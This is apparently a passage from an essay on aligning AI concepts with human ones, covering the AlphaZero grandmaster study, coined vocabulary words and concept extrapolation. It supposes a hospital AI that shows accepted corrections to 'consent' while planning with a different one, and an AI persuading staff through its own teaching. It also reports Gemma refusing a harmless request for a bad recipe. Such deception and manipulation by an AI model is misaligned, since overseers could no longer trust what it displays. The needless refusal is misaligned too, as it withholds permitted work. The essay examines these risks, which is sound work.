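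Even a perfect mapping into human concepts would miss effects that people have no concept for. Suppose the staff ask for effective pain relief with no lasting side effects, and two drugs do equally well on everything they can describe. One of them also changes patients in a way that nobody has a concept for, but that people would mind if they understood it. Both plans have the same human description, so u(τ(a)) is the same for both, and the AI is free to choose the cheaper drug. In the earlier hospital examples, the AI lacked a distinction that people had, but here the people lack it, so a better τ cannot help them.

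This matters more if AI systems choose their means using unfamiliar concepts, and there is some evidence from chess that they do. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied a neural network that plays at grandmaster level. Its method detected human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in the network's early layers, but only 50–65% in the deeper layers, which contribute more to the network's playing strength. The deeper layers may still contain those concepts in a form the method couldn't detect.

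*Constituting What Counts* suggests that people should decide which lasting things exist, such as patients, and machines should work out the processes that involve them, such as operations. It justifies this division by accountability, not by any inability of machines. This division would keep an AI from dropping patients from its framework, but many of the things people object to are processes. Staff who had settled what counts as a patient would still need to say which ways of treating patients are unacceptable.

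People could instead refuse any plan that they can't describe. This would exclude the strangest methods, but every description leaves out details. For example, "Give the patient a painkiller" covers both drugs. The rule protects people best when the AI also has to use familiar methods, because people already know from experience what effects the omitted details tend to have.

An AI can do less if it is limited to what people can verify. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes one approach, in which an AI turns what it knows into code that people can verify, as a form of capability reduction. For example, a physicist could write a program for steering a rocket, but not one that reproduces how they recognise their own mother. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that no finite verifier can certify every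 acceptable case once cases can be arbitrarily complex. A rule that allows only certified plans must then reject some harmless ones, though the theorem doesn't show how many of those would have been useful. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* highlights a study of agents handling transactions, in which blocking most of the unsafe actions did not reliably lead the agents to complete tasks safely.

People lose little when the limit on an AI is narrow, as in Dalrymple and colleagues' example of a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. They lose much more in fields where they want an AI because it finds methods they would never have thought of.

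### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

The cost would fall if people could learn the AI's concepts. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tested this with a program that taught itself chess without human games. AlphaZero compares possible sequences of moves before choosing one. For each position they studied, the researchers took the sequence it preferred and worse ones that it had considered. They then looked for a direction v in its activations, using as few components as possible:

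minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ at every step t,

where z⁺ and z⁻ are the activations for the better and worse sequences. The direction represents something that the better plan has more of throughout. They reversed the inequality for plans that work by avoiding something.

Most of these directions were not useful new concepts. To filter them, the researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right moves, trained it on examples of a concept and tested it on new examples. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then kept only concepts that they could reconstruct better from AlphaZero's games than from human ones, which removed 27.1% of the rest and left fewer than 2 in 100 of the original candidates.

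Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts. They studied AlphaZero's solutions, without labels or explanations, and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

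Together, the grandmasters went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles to solving 24 of 51. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, but the spread of results across concepts implies at least 0.3, so the improvement is less certain than the reported error suggests. The grandmasters may also have learned to look for stranger moves rather than learning the concepts. Schut and colleagues think this is less likely because these players already search for unusual ideas, and they describe the study as a proof of concept.

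In one puzzle, AlphaZero used a bishop to provoke a small weakness near the opposing king, then gave up its queen for a knight and a bishop several moves later. Players normally avoid such a trade, which worked here only because of the weakness. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles before studying it and two of four afterward. The plan combined familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, so this may not have been a conceptual gap in the strict sense.

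The study gives some reason to hope that experts can learn from a machine's concepts. But the researchers chose concepts that another program could learn quickly, so we can infer little from the results about how many of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn. The players also already had the same end as AlphaZero, which was to win.

### New words for machine concepts

The grandmasters learned without a vocabulary, but people need a word for a concept to use it in an instruction. Hewitt and colleagues propose coining new words that people and models can share, either to teach the model a human concept or to give people a name for one of the model's own. They add a word to a model's vocabulary and train only the numbers that represent it. Each training example pairs a request containing the word with one reply that fits the concept and one that doesn't.

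Most of the tests concern human concepts. When researchers asked Gemma in ordinary English to meet length requirements, it never did, but it met them much more often when they replaced "ensure" with a new word. Another word made its answers more varied. In the later study, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues trained words for seven simple concepts, including flattery and wrong answers. On average, the words closed 92% of the gap between the model's usual behaviour and the training examples, though the word for long replies closed only 36%.

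Going in the other direction, by putting a model's own concept into a word, is harder. To capture Gemma's idea of a good reply, Hewitt and colleagues had it score its replies and trained a new word on the best and worst. Gemma gave an average of 3.8 out of 5 to replies that were "extremely" good in this sense, and 3.2 to replies that were "extremely not" good. When the researchers asked for an "extremely not" good tiramisu recipe, Gemma refused, whereas a person would probably have written a bad recipe. The word revealed something about how Gemma judges replies, but the difference in scores was modest.

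A model can also describe what a new word means to it. To check a description, the researchers substitute it for the word and see whether the model behaves the same way. On average, the models' longer descriptions closed 83% of the gap. This is good evidence that a description works on the model, but not that people will understand it correctly. "Lack", Gemma's own synonym for a word that meant a one-sentence answer, came from this kind of test.

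### Extending and repairing concepts

New situations can also make it unclear how to apply concepts that both sides already have. Stuart Armstrong calls the task of extending such concepts well "concept extrapolation". An AI would look for several ways to extend a concept that all fit the examples so far, and where they disagree, it would ask people or act cautiously. If every willing patient in the examples had signed a form, the hospital AI would consider both "has signed" and "is willing" as possible meanings of the concept, and would ask about a patient who had signed under pressure.

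Asking people yes-or-no questions is a sensible way to find ambiguities before they do harm. Ten well-chosen questions could distinguish about 1,000 candidate extensions. But the right extension has to be among the candidates, and an AI with no way to represent willingness would never ask whether people are willing. People also have to be able to answer the questions.

Subramonyam and colleagues propose settling such differences in conversation. In their "Alignment Games", a person who notices a mismatch can change the information the AI uses, how it interprets that information, or the interpretation itself. In the poster example, the person might mention that children will see the poster from across a hallway, ask the AI to think of a museum rather than a birthday party, or tell it to put readability before novelty. The AI's response shows whether the change worked, and the person and the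 AI continue until any remaining differences don't matter for the task.

This standard is practical, but it covers only the task at hand, and an adequate mapping also has to rank new outcomes correctly. Subramonyam and colleagues also do not assume that the interpretation an AI displays faithfully reflects its internal state. For example, a hospital AI could accept every correction to the definition of "consent" it displays and still plan with a different one.

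### Would new concepts change what people value?

If people learn new concepts to state their ends, those ends may change. The term "informed consent" entered American law only in 1957. As the idea spread, many people came to object to operations that they would once have called good treatment. An AI that had preserved their earlier judgments would have preserved what most people now consider a mistake.

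One response is that the new concept helped people see what they had cared about all along, such as control over their own bodies. That is plausible for informed consent. But people who adopt a concept usually approve of the change afterwards, even if someone manipulated them into it, so their approval is weak evidence that the change was an improvement.

A stricter response would let new concepts separate outcomes that people used to rank equally, but not reverse any existing preference. Suppose people value treatments A and B at 1 and treatment C at 0.8. A new concept could lower B to 0.9, but not to 0.5, because B would then fall below C. This rule would limit how far an AI could shift people's values by teaching them new concepts. But if it had applied before people had the concept of informed consent, they would have had to keep preferring a successful operation without consent to a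 slightly less successful one with it. It seems better to have people examine a reversal more closely than to forbid it.

Who teaches the concept also matters. In the chess study, the correct answer to each puzzle was AlphaZero's own move, so the scores measured how much the grandmasters had come to agree with AlphaZero. That is reasonable in chess, because AlphaZero's results show that its moves are good, but nobody can check a concept of good treatment by counting wins. If the hospital AI taught the staff its own concept and then tested them on it, rising scores could mean that they understood the concept better or that the AI had persuaded them to accept it.

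People could reduce this risk by learning concepts that yield predictions they can test, and by comparing their judgements with those of colleagues who haven't had the same lessons. Ammann also wants different groups of affected people to deliberate about which risks are acceptable, so that a specification doesn't depend only on those who write it. If an AI teaches the staff to recognise a side effect that nobody had named, they can look for it in their patients and decide for themselves how much it matters.
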